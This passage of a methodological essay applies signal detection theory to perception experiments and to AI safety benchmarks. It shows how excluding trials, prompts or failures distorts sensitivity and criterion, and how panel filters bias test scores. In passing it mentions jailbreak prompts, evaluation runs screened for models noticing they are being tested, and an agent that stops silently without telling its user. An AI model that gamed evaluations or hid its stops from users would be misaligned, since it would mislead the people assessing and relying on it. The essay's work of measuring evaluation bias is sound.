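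More trials do not help in the same way when researchers select by rating. With a million trials, they would know the accuracy in the lowest category very precisely, but they could still infer little from it about d′ for the condition as a whole. Evaluators who keep only the runs in which an AI model does not mention being tested are likewise selecting each run by a report from that run alone.

### How the criterion changes the "unseen" trials

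Which trials fall in the lowest category also depends on how cautious people are. Suppose the evidence for a stimulus averages 0 when it is absent and 2 when it is present, again with a standard deviation of 1, and a person says "seen" whenever the evidence is above 0.5. When a stimulus is present, the evidence then averages 0.06 on "unseen" trials and 2.14 on "seen" trials. If the person raises the criterion to 1.5, the averages rise to 0.86 and 2.51. Both rise because the trials that switch from "seen" to "unseen" had the weakest evidence in the "seen" group but have the strongest in the "unseen" group. A researcher would therefore find more processing of "unseen" stimuli in cautious people, even if every stimulus had the same effect on everyone.

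Neuroscientists have tested this by recording EEG while people looked for a square in a rapid stream of textures. In one condition people lost a little money for each miss, and in the other for each false alarm. One group pressed a button when they saw the square. Another used the Perceptual Awareness Scale and was told to report only what they experienced. The fines still shifted the second group's criterion by about 1.2 standard deviations, while d′ changed by only 0.3.

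A classifier trained to detect from the recordings whether a square was present did better in the strict condition than in the lenient one, but only after the researchers sorted the trials into "seen" and "unseen". In the button group the difference was in the "unseen" trials, and in the rating group it was mostly in the "seen" ones. Simulations showed that either pattern can occur, depending on how sensitive people are and how cautious they are overall. The fines were designed to move the criterion a long way, so the distortion may be smaller in ordinary experiments. But it is hard to correct, because researchers usually don't know where people have placed their criterion.

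### If ratings and choices use different evidence

The calculations for squares and diamonds assume that a person rates the stimulus and identifies it from the same evidence. Schmidt and colleagues accept that this may not be quite true. With the original wording of the Perceptual Awareness Scale, people mainly rate whether they saw something, not which shape they saw. To make the ratings match the identification task, researchers would need labels that run from having no idea which shape it was to being certain. In the prime experiment, people identified the prime better when they did all three tasks on each trial than when they did them in separate sessions, but their visibility ratings did not rise to match.

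*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* uses a two-dimensional model. Evidence on trials with no stimulus is centred on one point. Evidence on square and diamond trials is centred one unit from that point, in directions at right angles to each other, so the true d′ between the shapes is √2, or about 1.41. People rate visibility by how far the evidence on a trial lies from the no-stimulus point, so each rating covers a ring around that point. Measured d′ is too low in the innermost circle, where there is little evidence for either shape, and too high in the outer rings. The error therefore occurs even when people rate visibility on a different basis from the one they use to choose between shapes.

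In that model, however, both answers still depend on the same two pieces of evidence. If a rating depended on something unrelated to the choice, such as the overall brightness of the flash, sorting by rating would not change the two distributions, and every rating category, including the lowest, would have the same d′ as the whole condition. That would remove the calculation error, but it would make the lowest-rated trials even less suitable as examples of unconscious perception.

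Selecting trials works best if sensitivity changes from one trial to the next. Suppose a person's attention lapses on half of the trials, so that d′ is 0 on those and 2 on the rest, and the ratings track the difference perfectly. Accuracy would be 50% on the low-rated trials and 84% on the others. Sensitivity really would be zero on the low-rated trials, and the overall accuracy of 67% would describe neither kind of trial. Stockart and colleagues rely on something like this when they say that awareness fluctuates. It cannot happen under the standard model, in which all the variation between trials with the same stimulus is random noise around a fixed d′.

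The accuracies from the prime experiment can't settle which picture is right. A single distribution with a moderate d′ could produce the 59.0% accuracy at the lowest rating. So could a mixture in which about a quarter of the trials had a d′ of 2 but were rated too low, and the rest were truly blind. Schmidt (2013) observes that the idea of two separate states, one in which the person perceives the stimulus and one in which they don't, has a long history in perception research as threshold theory. Its supporters worked out elaborate corrections for guesses and mistaken reports. Researchers who simply keep the "not seen" trials make no such correction, and they would struggle to, because nobody can check from outside which state a person was in.

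### Varying visibility by experiment

Schmidt and colleagues want experimenters to stop sorting trials altogether. Instead, experimenters would vary the visibility of the stimulus in several steps and measure both awareness and processing at each step, using all the trials. Experimenters could then test whether the two measures change together.

Most research on unconscious processing looks for a simple dissociation, in which people show some processing but no awareness. *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression* explains that this is convincing only if the awareness measure captures every relevant aspect of what people consciously perceive. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) instead recommends looking for a double dissociation, in which one experimental change moves the awareness and processing measures in opposite directions. The best-known examples use a mask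 that follows the prime and fits around its outline. With suitable stimuli, lengthening the interval between prime and mask strengthens the priming effect while people get worse at identifying the prime.

Suppose that a single quantity s, the conscious information about the prime, determines both awareness, f(s), and the priming effect, g(s), and that neither function decreases as s increases. If awareness is higher at a short interval than at a long one, s must also be higher at the short interval, so the priming effect there must be at least as large as at the long one. In these experiments it is smaller, so a single quantity can't be responsible for both. The awareness measure can be crude, as long as it does not systematically respond in the wrong direction. The prime can also be visible throughout, so researchers don't have to prove a complete absence of awareness or exclude anyone for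 having seen it.

Double dissociations do not appear in every experiment, but researchers can sometimes create one. Biafora and Schmidt varied both the timing and the contrast of the mask. Timing controlled the strength of priming, while contrast affected how well people could identify the prime and had little effect on priming. By choosing the right contrast for each timing, they made identification get worse as priming grew stronger. In another experiment, Schmidt and colleagues used an illusion that made the darker of two plainly visible primes look lighter than the other, but that prime still affected responses as the darker one.

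This approach conflicts with the advice to collect every measure on the same trial. When people in the prime experiment did one task per session, priming grew with the interval while identification got worse. When they did all three tasks on every trial, they responded to the target about 160 milliseconds more slowly and priming shrank with the interval, so the double dissociation disappeared. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that giving three answers on every trial damages the process under study. But the three-task sessions always came last, so practice may explain some of the change, particularly the improvement in identifying the prime.

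Stockart and colleagues list double dissociations among their unresolved issues. They say that a single process can sometimes produce one, that detecting one reliably often takes many participants, and that researchers have so far found them mainly in low-level processing of fairly simple stimuli. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* replies to the first point that the single process would need a measure that decreases as awareness increases, and that such a measure would undermine a simple dissociation as well. The third point is harder to dismiss, since many of the field's most disputed claims, including unconscious arithmetic, concern complex processing. Experimenters would have to find a change to the stimulus that strengthens such processing while weakening awareness.

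## What exclusions do to sensitivity and criterion in safety evaluations

Several studies from 2026 calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) for AI models. They mostly find that a model's criterion is easier to change than its sensitivity. Evaluators can also change the measured value of either one without altering the model, by leaving out prompts or responses. The effect depends on which ones they leave out.

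### Studies that report d′ and c

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's request. The prompts covered eight priorities (such as answering directly or refusing anything harmful) at three levels of detail. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, and three commercial models answered 28 to 30. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower c when refusing came first. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of priority affected d′ slightly, with averages of 2.46 for answering first and 2.25 for prompts that asked for sufficient evidence.

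Adding an image can also shift the criterion. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* covers 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 settings in total. The researchers sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests with and without a plain white image. The image clearly shifted c in 17 settings, making the model refuse more in 10 and less in 7. With the image, for example, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 40% to 74% of harmless requests and from 90% to 97% of harmful ones. The image also clearly changed d′ in 11 settings, lowering it in 8 and raising it in 3. In Pixtral-12B, the main change was in d′. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 48% to 24%, while its refusals of harmless ones stayed at about 4%.

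*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and should stop or ask a question in the other, which differs by a single change such as a contradictory instruction. Stopping when it should is a hit, and stopping when it should act is a false alarm. Across 17 models, sensitivity (d′) ranged from 0.99 to 2.06. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same d′ (1.78 and 1.73), but the criterion (c) was 0.47 for GPT-5.5 and 0.01 for Opus, so GPT-5.5 needed much more evidence before it stopped. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), so the newer model was more inclined to act but hardly better at telling when it should.

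The team also added a strongly worded instruction to check for problems before acting. The instruction lowered c in all three models and raised d′ in two of them, from 1.49 to 1.90 in Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote it with full knowledge of the benchmark's categories, so the models probably learned from it what to look for, as well as becoming more cautious. In Opus 4.7, d′ hardly changed, and the agent's completion rate on tasks it should have done fell by 20 percentage points.

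*Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports an attempt to move the criterion by training. To make four models readier to act, the researchers altered their internal activations, then trained an unaltered copy of each model to imitate the altered version. The criterion moved toward acting. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but a stricter test ruled out a sizeable change in only two of the four models. Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity in all four and also moved the criterion.

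In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a fresh conversation. A correctly predicted refusal counts as a hit. Llama 3.1 405B had higher sensitivity than GPT-5.2 (a d′ of 3.29 versus 2.40), but its predictions were less accurate (80% correct versus 89%). Llama predicted refusal far too readily, with a criterion (c) of −0.86. Gondil didn't try to change sensitivity or criterion, so this is evidence that a model can have high sensitivity and a strongly biased criterion, but not that one is easier to change than the other.

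The best evidence that only the criterion changed therefore comes from the experiments on more detailed system prompts, the DeepSeek update and imitation training. In the other experiments, sensitivity and criterion often both changed, but the change in criterion (c) was usually larger or more consistent.

### Dropping prompts that reviewers labelled ambiguous

Suppose a benchmark has 200 unsafe and 200 safe requests, and reviewers label 100 of each as ambiguous before any model sees them. A model refuses 95% of the clearly unsafe requests and 5% of the clearly safe ones. Among the ambiguous requests, it refuses 70% of the unsafe ones and 40% of the safe ones. Over all 400 requests, it refuses 82.5% of the unsafe ones and 22.5% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.69. Excluding the ambiguous requests raises d′ to 3.29.

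Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how well the model handles a mixture of easy and hard requests, and the higher one measures how well it handles easy requests. The reviewers didn't use the model's answers when choosing which requests to exclude, so the higher figure isn't a result of lucky runs and should be similar on a second test. It is misleading if readers take it as a score for the full benchmark or compare it with another model's score on all 400 requests.

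Exclusions can also shift the criterion, because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the safe and unsafe requests in the test. If reviewers drop only the ambiguous safe requests, c rises from −0.09 to 0.36, and a model that seemed slightly biased toward refusing now seems biased against it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives this dependence on the mix of examples as a reason not to compare criteria between benchmarks.

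Excluding requests by a label fixed in advance may also remove different requests from the ones the label suggests. Gondil's 300 requests spanned five levels of harm, with level 3 called "borderline" and level 4 "likely harmful". Models refused 0.3% of level 3 requests but 57% of level 4 requests. Dropping the "borderline" level would have removed requests on which the models' behaviour was almost completely predictable and kept the ones on which it varied.

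### Dropping uncertain responses

Keeping only confident responses exaggerates existing sensitivity, as it did for the observer whose d′ of 1 appeared to be 1.41, but it can't create sensitivity where there is none.

Gondil asked the models to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5. Keeping only the predictions rated 5 raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 95.7% to 98.3% and discarded 15% of its predictions. Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.4%, with 35% of its predictions discarded. GPT-5.2 gained less than one point. Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.3%, which means that about 94% of its less confident predictions were correct. So this filter raises a model's measured accuracy only if the model's confidence is higher when its evidence is stronger.

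Gondil proposes the filter for running a system in which people review the low-confidence cases, so those cases still get an answer. When an evaluator applies the same filter to a benchmark score, those cases are left out of the results.

### Dropping errors

Suppose a model refuses at random. It faces 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests and refuses 50 of each, which gives 50 hits, 50 misses, 50 false alarms and 50 correct rejections. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 50%, so d′ is 0. A team then reads the model's mistakes, decides that 20 misses and 20 false alarms came from unfair items, and removes those items. The hit rate rises to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, and the false-alarm rate falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Now d′ is about 0.64, although the model still refuses at random.

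| Responses removed | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 misses and 20 false alarms | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 20 misses only | 62.5% | 50% | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| 20 false alarms only | 50% | 37.5% | 0.32 | +0.16 |
| 20 of each of the four outcomes | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary significance test on the remaining 160 responses gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the result looks solid. A larger benchmark makes the problem worse, because with 20,000 requests and the same 40% of errors removed, d′ would still be 0.64 but the uncertainty around it would be tiny.

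Removing a share m of the misses multiplies the ratio of hits to misses by 1/(1 − m). Removing a share f of the false alarms multiplies the ratio of false alarms to correct rejections by 1 − f. Either removal raises d′. In this example, the shifts in c cancel if the team removes equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If the team reviews only one kind of mistake, c changes too, and the model looks more willing to refuse when misses are removed or less willing when false alarms are removed.

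The team in the opening example removed 40 of 120 misses and no other items. This increased the hit rate from 88% to 91.7%, which raises d′ by about 0.21 and lowers c by about 0.10, regardless of how the model handles safe requests. Audits that look for flawed items only among a model's failures work the same way.

In agent evaluations, an evaluator may be tempted to exclude runs from only one half of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues found that on 37.6% of the tasks Kimi K2.5 should have declined, it held back from acting but never told the user so. They scored these runs as failures because a silent stop gives the user nothing to act on. If an evaluator instead dropped them as uninformative, Kimi's success rate on the tasks it should have declined would rise from 52% to about 84%. With the other half of the benchmark unchanged, d′ would rise by about 0.9 and c would fall by nearly 0.5.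 Liu and colleagues kept the runs and published the scores with no credit, half credit and full credit for a silent stop, so readers can see how much the decision matters.

Selecting on outcomes sometimes has little effect. The same team reports how often an agent stopped when it should have, counting only the pairs in which it completed the other task correctly. In the experiment with added instructions, this filter changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and instruction, and usually by less than 1.5. Pan and Pan's identity implies that success on one task of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. But the filtered pairs can't give a meaningful d′, because the filter removes every false alarm.

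### Answers without a verdict

Some requests have no score because they timed out or the judge model returned no label. When the blank-image study calculates the shift in c, it removes a request both with and without the image if either score is missing. Otherwise, a model that timed out on hard requests only when it had an image would be scored on easier requests with the image than without it.

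The pairing doesn't show what the missing answers would have been, but their number limits how much they could have changed c. Among the 17 settings with published counts, the worst case was 36 missing answers out of 1,319 harmless requests. The effect on c would be greatest in a setting with very few refusals. The lowest refusal rate for harmless requests with the blank image was 2.4%. If all 36 missing answers had been refusals in a setting like that, the rate would have been 5.1% and c would have been about 0.17 lower. Three of the 17 clear shifts are smaller than that, and the other 14 range from 0.26 to 0.95.

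Other studies treat missing answers differently, and the choice can favour a particular result. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded a response when the provider's filter blocked a request to one of the commercial models and returned nothing. If those filters mostly block unsafe requests, this exclusion removes cases that a user would experience as correct refusals, and makes d′ too low for the system as a whole. The exclusion may still be right for the model alone, since the filter is a separate program. The blank-image study counts empty answers as refusals, but it had only nine of them.

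*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses both approaches. On their own questions, the researchers drop replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no", which affects at most one of 1,880 questions per model. On other benchmarks, they count unreadable replies as decisions not to act. One Mistral model gave 12.5% unreadable replies on a test of when to use a tool. If those replies were spread evenly, dropping them would have raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by a seventh and made the model look more ready to act.

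### Whether refusals fit the theory

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes how to check the equal-spread assumption behind d′ and c. Researchers measure the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds and plot z(H) against z(FA). If the evidence is normally distributed, the points form a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two spreads, so a slope of 1 means the spreads are equal.

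*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) ran this check on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 168,000 answers to factual questions. The evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

Refusals may behave differently, but a slope like that would matter. Suppose the evidence of harm averages 0 for safe requests, with a spread of 1, and μ for unsafe requests, with a spread of 1/s. If the model refuses above a threshold t, then z(FA) = −t and z(H) = s(μ − t), so the usual formula gives

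d′ = sμ + (1 − s)t.

With s = 0.6 and μ = 2.5, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 increases d′ from 1.5 to 2.3, so the model appears to get better at recognising harm even though it only refuses less.

Gupta and Tanwisuth assume equal spread when they draw their ROC curves, which they say they did not measure by sweeping a threshold. The blank-image data give two points per setting, one with the image and one without. With reasoning on, MiMo-VL-7B-RL refused less when it had the image, and its d′ rose by 0.36. A line through its two points has a slope of about 0.68, so unequal spread alone could explain the rise. With reasoning off, the same model's slope is about 1.5, well outside Cacioli's range. Two points can't distinguish unequal spread from a real change in sensitivity.

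The researchers also ran a check that doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. Within each set of requests, they compared the number that switched from answered to refused when the image was added with the number that switched from refused to answered. In all 14 settings where both sets changed clearly, they moved in the same direction. That supports their conclusion that the image changes how willing a model is to refuse, though d′ could still have changed by a smaller amount.

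Changing the temperature is not a good way to get more points. In Cacioli's data, a higher temperature moved the criterion, but it also moved the measured sensitivity because it changed which answers the models gave.

The theory also assumes that evidence varies by degree, and some models don't respond that way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asked models whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and used a fixed rule to score how much the tool would help or harm. In 19 of 21 models, the share of "yes" answers jumped between tools that would make things slightly worse and tools that would make no difference. The share was flat on either side of the jump, and no model reliably said "yes" more often to very helpful tools than to slightly helpful ones. If refusals follow the same pattern, dropping mildly harmful requests would barely change the hit rate, and therefore d′.

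A measured criterion can reflect a preference for a particular answer word. The researchers reversed some questions so that "no" meant using the tool. Of the 16 models they tested this way, 4 had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "no". The other 12 were reluctant under both wordings.

### Test sets with only one kind of request

A benchmark with no safe requests provides no false-alarm rate, so it cannot be used to estimate d′. A hit rate of 98%, for example, fits a model with a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.05 as well as one with a d′ of 4.1 and a c of 0. Excluding every safe request from a mixed benchmark has the same effect. HarmBench, which supplied 400 of Gupta and Tanwisuth's 600 unsafe requests, contains only harmful requests. Their 250 safe requests all came from another benchmark, XSTest, so part of their d′ may reflect differences between the two benchmarks.

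Software can still print a d′ in this situation, because the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1 turns zero cases out of zero into 0.5 out of 1, a rate of 50% that comes from no data. This seems to have happened in one of Gondil's analyses. He sorted requests by how often each model refused them, and reported that GPT-5.2's d′ for predicting its own refusals fell from 1.78 on "safe" requests (refused 0–20% of the time) to 0.51 on "leaning safe" ones (20–40%). Each request had three wordings, so a single refusal puts it at 33%, and the "safe" group therefore contains no refusals to predict. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal for 3.6% of that group. Combined with a 50% hit rate, that gives a d′ of −z(0.036) = 1.80, almost exactly the reported value.

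The figure of 0.51 has a different problem, which is that Gondil chose the "leaning safe" group by its results. The group consists of requests that GPT-5.2 refused in one wording and answered in the others. Even if a model's predictions matched the true refusal rate of every request in the group, they could not identify which wording it would refuse. Neither problem affects GPT-5.2's d′ of 2.40 for all requests together.

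## Keeping test items because models fail them

Gondil sorted requests by how each model had answered them, but only to analyse his results. Other evaluators use models' answers to build the test itself, keeping items that models have failed and leaving out those they pass. They usually do this because nearly every model has come to pass nearly every item, so they can no longer use the scores to tell models apart. Suppose two models both pass the same 900 of 1,000 items, and one passes 50 of the remaining 100 while the other passes 40. They score 95% and 94% on the full test but 50% and 40% on the hard items, and the evaluators have only a tenth as many items to run. The statistical evidence is no stronger, though, because the whole difference comes from the same 100 items in both versions.

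A common way to find hard items is a panel filter, which tests a group of models on candidate items and keeps those that few models pass. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives two examples. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved, among other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. The hard subset of OR-Bench uses the same kind of rule for refusals.

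Some panel filters remove both the easiest and the hardest items. Wang and colleagues tried rules that drop an item if the panel's average pass rate on it is too high or too low, or if its estimated difficulty is too far outside the panel's range of ability. The narrowest rules left too few items for a statistical model of difficulty and ability to beat a simple baseline on held-out data.

Evaluators also write prompts to make one model fail and keep the ones that succeed, or collect real conversations in which a released model failed. Whichever method they use, the finished test is biased against the models whose failures they collected.

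### Circular analysis

Test designers knew about this problem long before language models. In *Validity, Reliability and Baloney* (1950), the psychologist Edward Cureton made up a test by throwing numbered tags for each of his students and recording which ones landed face up. He kept the tags whose results best matched the students' grades, and scores on those tags correlated strongly with the same grades. The throws were random, so new ones would have shown no real correlation.

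Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned of the same mistake in brain research. A researcher might pick the brain areas that respond most strongly to a task, then use the same recordings to measure how strongly those areas respond. They called this circular analysis, or double dipping. Li applies the term "circular analysis" to evaluators scoring models on items they chose using the same models' outputs.

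A panel of models that answer at random shows how large the effect can be. Suppose eight models each have an independent 50% chance of passing any item, and evaluators keep the items that fewer than four of them pass. The eight models average 31% on the kept items. A ninth model with the same chance of passing, which was not used in the selection, averages 50% on those items, and so do the original eight if the evaluators run them again.

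Some of the same items are hard for different real models, so a model whose failures were used to select items would regain only part of its lost score on a second run, as in the Beta(1, 9) example.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

In its system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety results, OpenAI described its Production Benchmarks as a new, more challenging set of conversations representative of how people really use its products. It planned to stop publishing the older, easier set.

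OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the benchmarks more narrowly, as representative of challenging production examples. OpenAI built them around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

On the challenging prompts about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses were unsafe. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns in ordinary conversations would potentially violate the harassment policy, a rate about 320 times lower. To make this estimate, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that the resulting estimates sometimes had significant biases.

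By July, OpenAI had validated the method more thoroughly. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, gave unsafe responses to 5.2% of the challenging prompts about sexual content. The forecast for ordinary ChatGPT traffic was 0.07%.

Much of this gap probably isn't caused by selecting failures. Most ordinary conversations give a model no occasion to produce harassment or sexual content, while a benchmark for one of those categories presumably consists of conversations that do. Even randomly chosen conversations about sex would have a much higher failure rate than ordinary traffic.

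Selecting failures matters more for comparisons between models. If some of the failures came from GPT-5.5, for example, the set would favour GPT-5.6 even if the two were equally safe overall. OpenAI refers only to "existing models", so readers can't tell which comparisons are affected. But the bias should favour newer models, so a fall in a new model's score is more convincing than a rise. The share of safe responses on gore fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas selecting earlier models' failures would tend to produce a rise.

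Forecasts for ordinary traffic don't always match changes in scores on the challenging prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the challenging sexual prompts (94.8% safe against 94.4%), but OpenAI forecast that violations in ordinary traffic would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. This is weak evidence that the two measures really disagree, because OpenAI tested several categories at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests.

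OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for ChatGPT, shows a larger disagreement. Its simulated conversations about self-harm were also built around cases that existing models handled badly. The updated Sol gave safe responses 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. The difficult cases may be too rare to show up in such a trial, or the simulations may exaggerate the change. OpenAI said it would investigate.

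Selecting failures seems to have made little difference in one case from the same update. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, on fact-heavy conversations, and on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol cut the error rate by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut it by about 30% on both the flagged and the fact-heavy conversations. If selecting failures had strongly favoured the newer models, they should have improved more on the flagged conversations than on the other sets.

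OpenAI kept this approach for its next generation of models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the description and the warning about production traffic, and its update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) again has a section on challenging prompts.

The Astra card also acknowledges the effect of selection in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused these less often than Astra did, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed against earlier models.

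Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That reduces the chance that Astra did well because it had been trained on similar attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage of facing attacks designed against other models. A separate test reduces that advantage by using attackers that converse with each model and adapt to its answers. Astra improved on that test too, so its better score on the fixed prompts is unlikely to be due only to how OpenAI chose them.

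### When one model's vote decides

OpenAI doesn't identify the models whose failures it used to select items, so outside researchers can't calculate how much the selection lowers those models' scores. Panel filters are easier to study because they follow an explicit rule that other researchers can apply to published results.

Li illustrates this with a panel of four models that keeps an item when fewer than half of them, meaning none or one, pass it. The table shows when the result of one model, A, changes whether the panel keeps the item.

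| Other three members who pass | If A fails | If A passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Removed |
| Two | Removed | Removed |
| Three | Removed | Removed |

A's vote decides an item only when exactly one of the others passes it. In the illustration, this happens on two items. A fails one, which stays in the test, and passes the other, which the filter removes. A's vote can therefore keep items that A failed or remove items that A passed, but never the reverse.

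To measure the cost, Li compares the items that the panel keeps with the ones it would have kept if an outside model had voted in A's place. Let e be the number of items kept only when A votes, all of which A failed. Let l be the number kept only when the outside model votes, all of which A passed. If the panel keeps n items when A votes, and A's pass rate is p on the items kept when the outside model votes, then A's own vote lowers its score by

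[e·p + l·(1 − p)] / n.

Nothing in this expression can be negative, so a model's own vote can lower its score but never raise it. Suppose the panel keeps 100 items when the outside model votes, and A passes 30 of them. If putting A back on the panel adds five items that A failed and removes five that it passed, A then passes 25 out of 100, and its own vote has lowered its score by 5 percentage points.

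This holds for any panel, threshold and set of items, as long as the scored outputs are the same ones used to select the items. The same algebra applies to safety tests. If evaluators keep the harmful requests that most of a panel complied with, counting a panel model's own vote can make that model look less safe but never safer. If they keep the harmless requests that the panel refused, counting its vote can only make the model look more prone to needless refusals.

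### The size of the penalty

The algebra determines the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li measured the size by drawing random panels from the models with published results on BigCodeBench's 1,140 programming tasks, and from 75 models with results on MMLU. For each member tested, he compared its score when an outside model replaced it on the panel with its score when the outside model replaced another member. Both panels therefore had the same number of members, including one outside model.

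On BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37), while a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.39. On MMLU, a member lost 6.48 points in a panel of eight and 1.03 in a panel of 64.

Eight models that pass items at random would each lose 19 points. Real models lose much less because they tend to agree. Many items are so easy or so hard that the other seven votes already decide whether the item is kept. In larger panels, the other votes also land exactly at the threshold less often. A panel of 96 has about 12 times as many possible vote counts as a panel of eight, and the BigCodeBench penalty was about a tenth as large.

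On MMLU the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points to about a sixth of that when the panel became eight times larger. It fell even more slowly when Li replaced a member together with the other panel members from its model line, such as Llama or Qwen. Larger random panels contained more models from the same line, so adding models reduced the line's influence less than it reduced the weight of each vote.

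### Which part of the penalty lasts

A member can fail an item because of a weakness that would show up again, or because of something particular to that attempt. The original scores don't show which, but a second set of outputs can. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with a detailed description inside the code and one with a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li had the panel vote using answers to the detailed version, then scored the members on their answers to the shorter one.

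With a panel of eight models, selecting items lowered the panel members' scores by 4.05 points on the answers used for selection and by 1.24 points on the answers not used. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, between 31% and 34% of this penalty remained on the unused answers, whichever version was used for selection. The change of items hardly affected ten models that were on neither panel, so the remaining penalty wasn't simply a result of the kept items being harder.

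In the earlier example of 100 items, A's vote replaced five items that A had passed with five that it had failed. If, in the other format, A passes 60% of the removed items and 27% of the added ones, the penalty is 5 × (60% − 27%), or about 1.7 points, a third of the original 5. The penalty would disappear if A did equally well on both groups, and it would stay at 5 points only if every pass and every failure repeated.

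About a third of the penalty therefore reflects weaknesses that carry over to a different wording of the same task. The other two thirds may include repeatable problems with one of the formats as well as luck. Running the same prompts again would separate luck from weakness more cleanly, but Li had only one run per model in each format. Scoring a panel member on new outputs thus removes much of its disadvantage but probably leaves some of it.

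Models related to the voters can also lose points, even if they didn't vote themselves. Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. One included four models from the same line. The other kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models from other lines that had similar pass rates, so the panels were about equally strong. He then scored non-voting models from the first line, using the format that had not been used in the voting.

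These models scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the items chosen by the concentrated panel than on those chosen by the more varied one, relative to similar models from unaffected lines. Li's plan, fixed before the run, classed any effect under one point as detectable but small. He detected the effect in six of the seven lines, all but Mistral. Only the Qwen line was large enough to test with 16 models on the panel, and at that size the effect was no longer detectable. A model can therefore lose points because its relatives helped choose the test, but the loss is much smaller than when it votes on the items itself.

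### Whether the filter changes the ranking

A penalty of a few points matters if readers treat the score as a failure rate, but it changes which model ranks first only if the models were already close. Li checked three published subsets of programming benchmarks and found no pair of models whose order clearly differed between a subset and its full benchmark.

Of the three subsets, only BigCodeBench-Hard was selected using model results. SWE-bench Lite selects tasks by scope and SWE-bench Verified selects them by human review, so those two provide little evidence about panel filters. On BigCodeBench-Hard, 935 of 11,628 model pairs changed order, but random subsets of the same size reordered between 615 and 975 pairs. Its selection rule therefore changed the ranking no more than random selection might have.

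The result was more mixed for MMLU-Pro, which retained 6,580 of the 14,042 original MMLU questions. Li's data included five of the eight models used to filter them. On the retained questions, these five scored 1.68 points lower than expected from comparable models, with effects ranging from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of 1.06 for Yi-6B. A gain doesn't contradict the algebra, because these scores came from different runs than the ones used for filtering.

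Among the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, compared with the 16 to 39 expected from random subsets. But 31 of the unrelated models scored between 24% and 27% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order meant little. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the random range of 1 to 8. No single change among the 75 models was large enough to establish a reversal.

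When Li added 79 models descended from the filter models, he found 36 established reversals. In each, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose line had accounted for four of the eight votes. Models near chance level also changed order more often than in random subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and correct answer, and so did Llama-2-7b's descendants.

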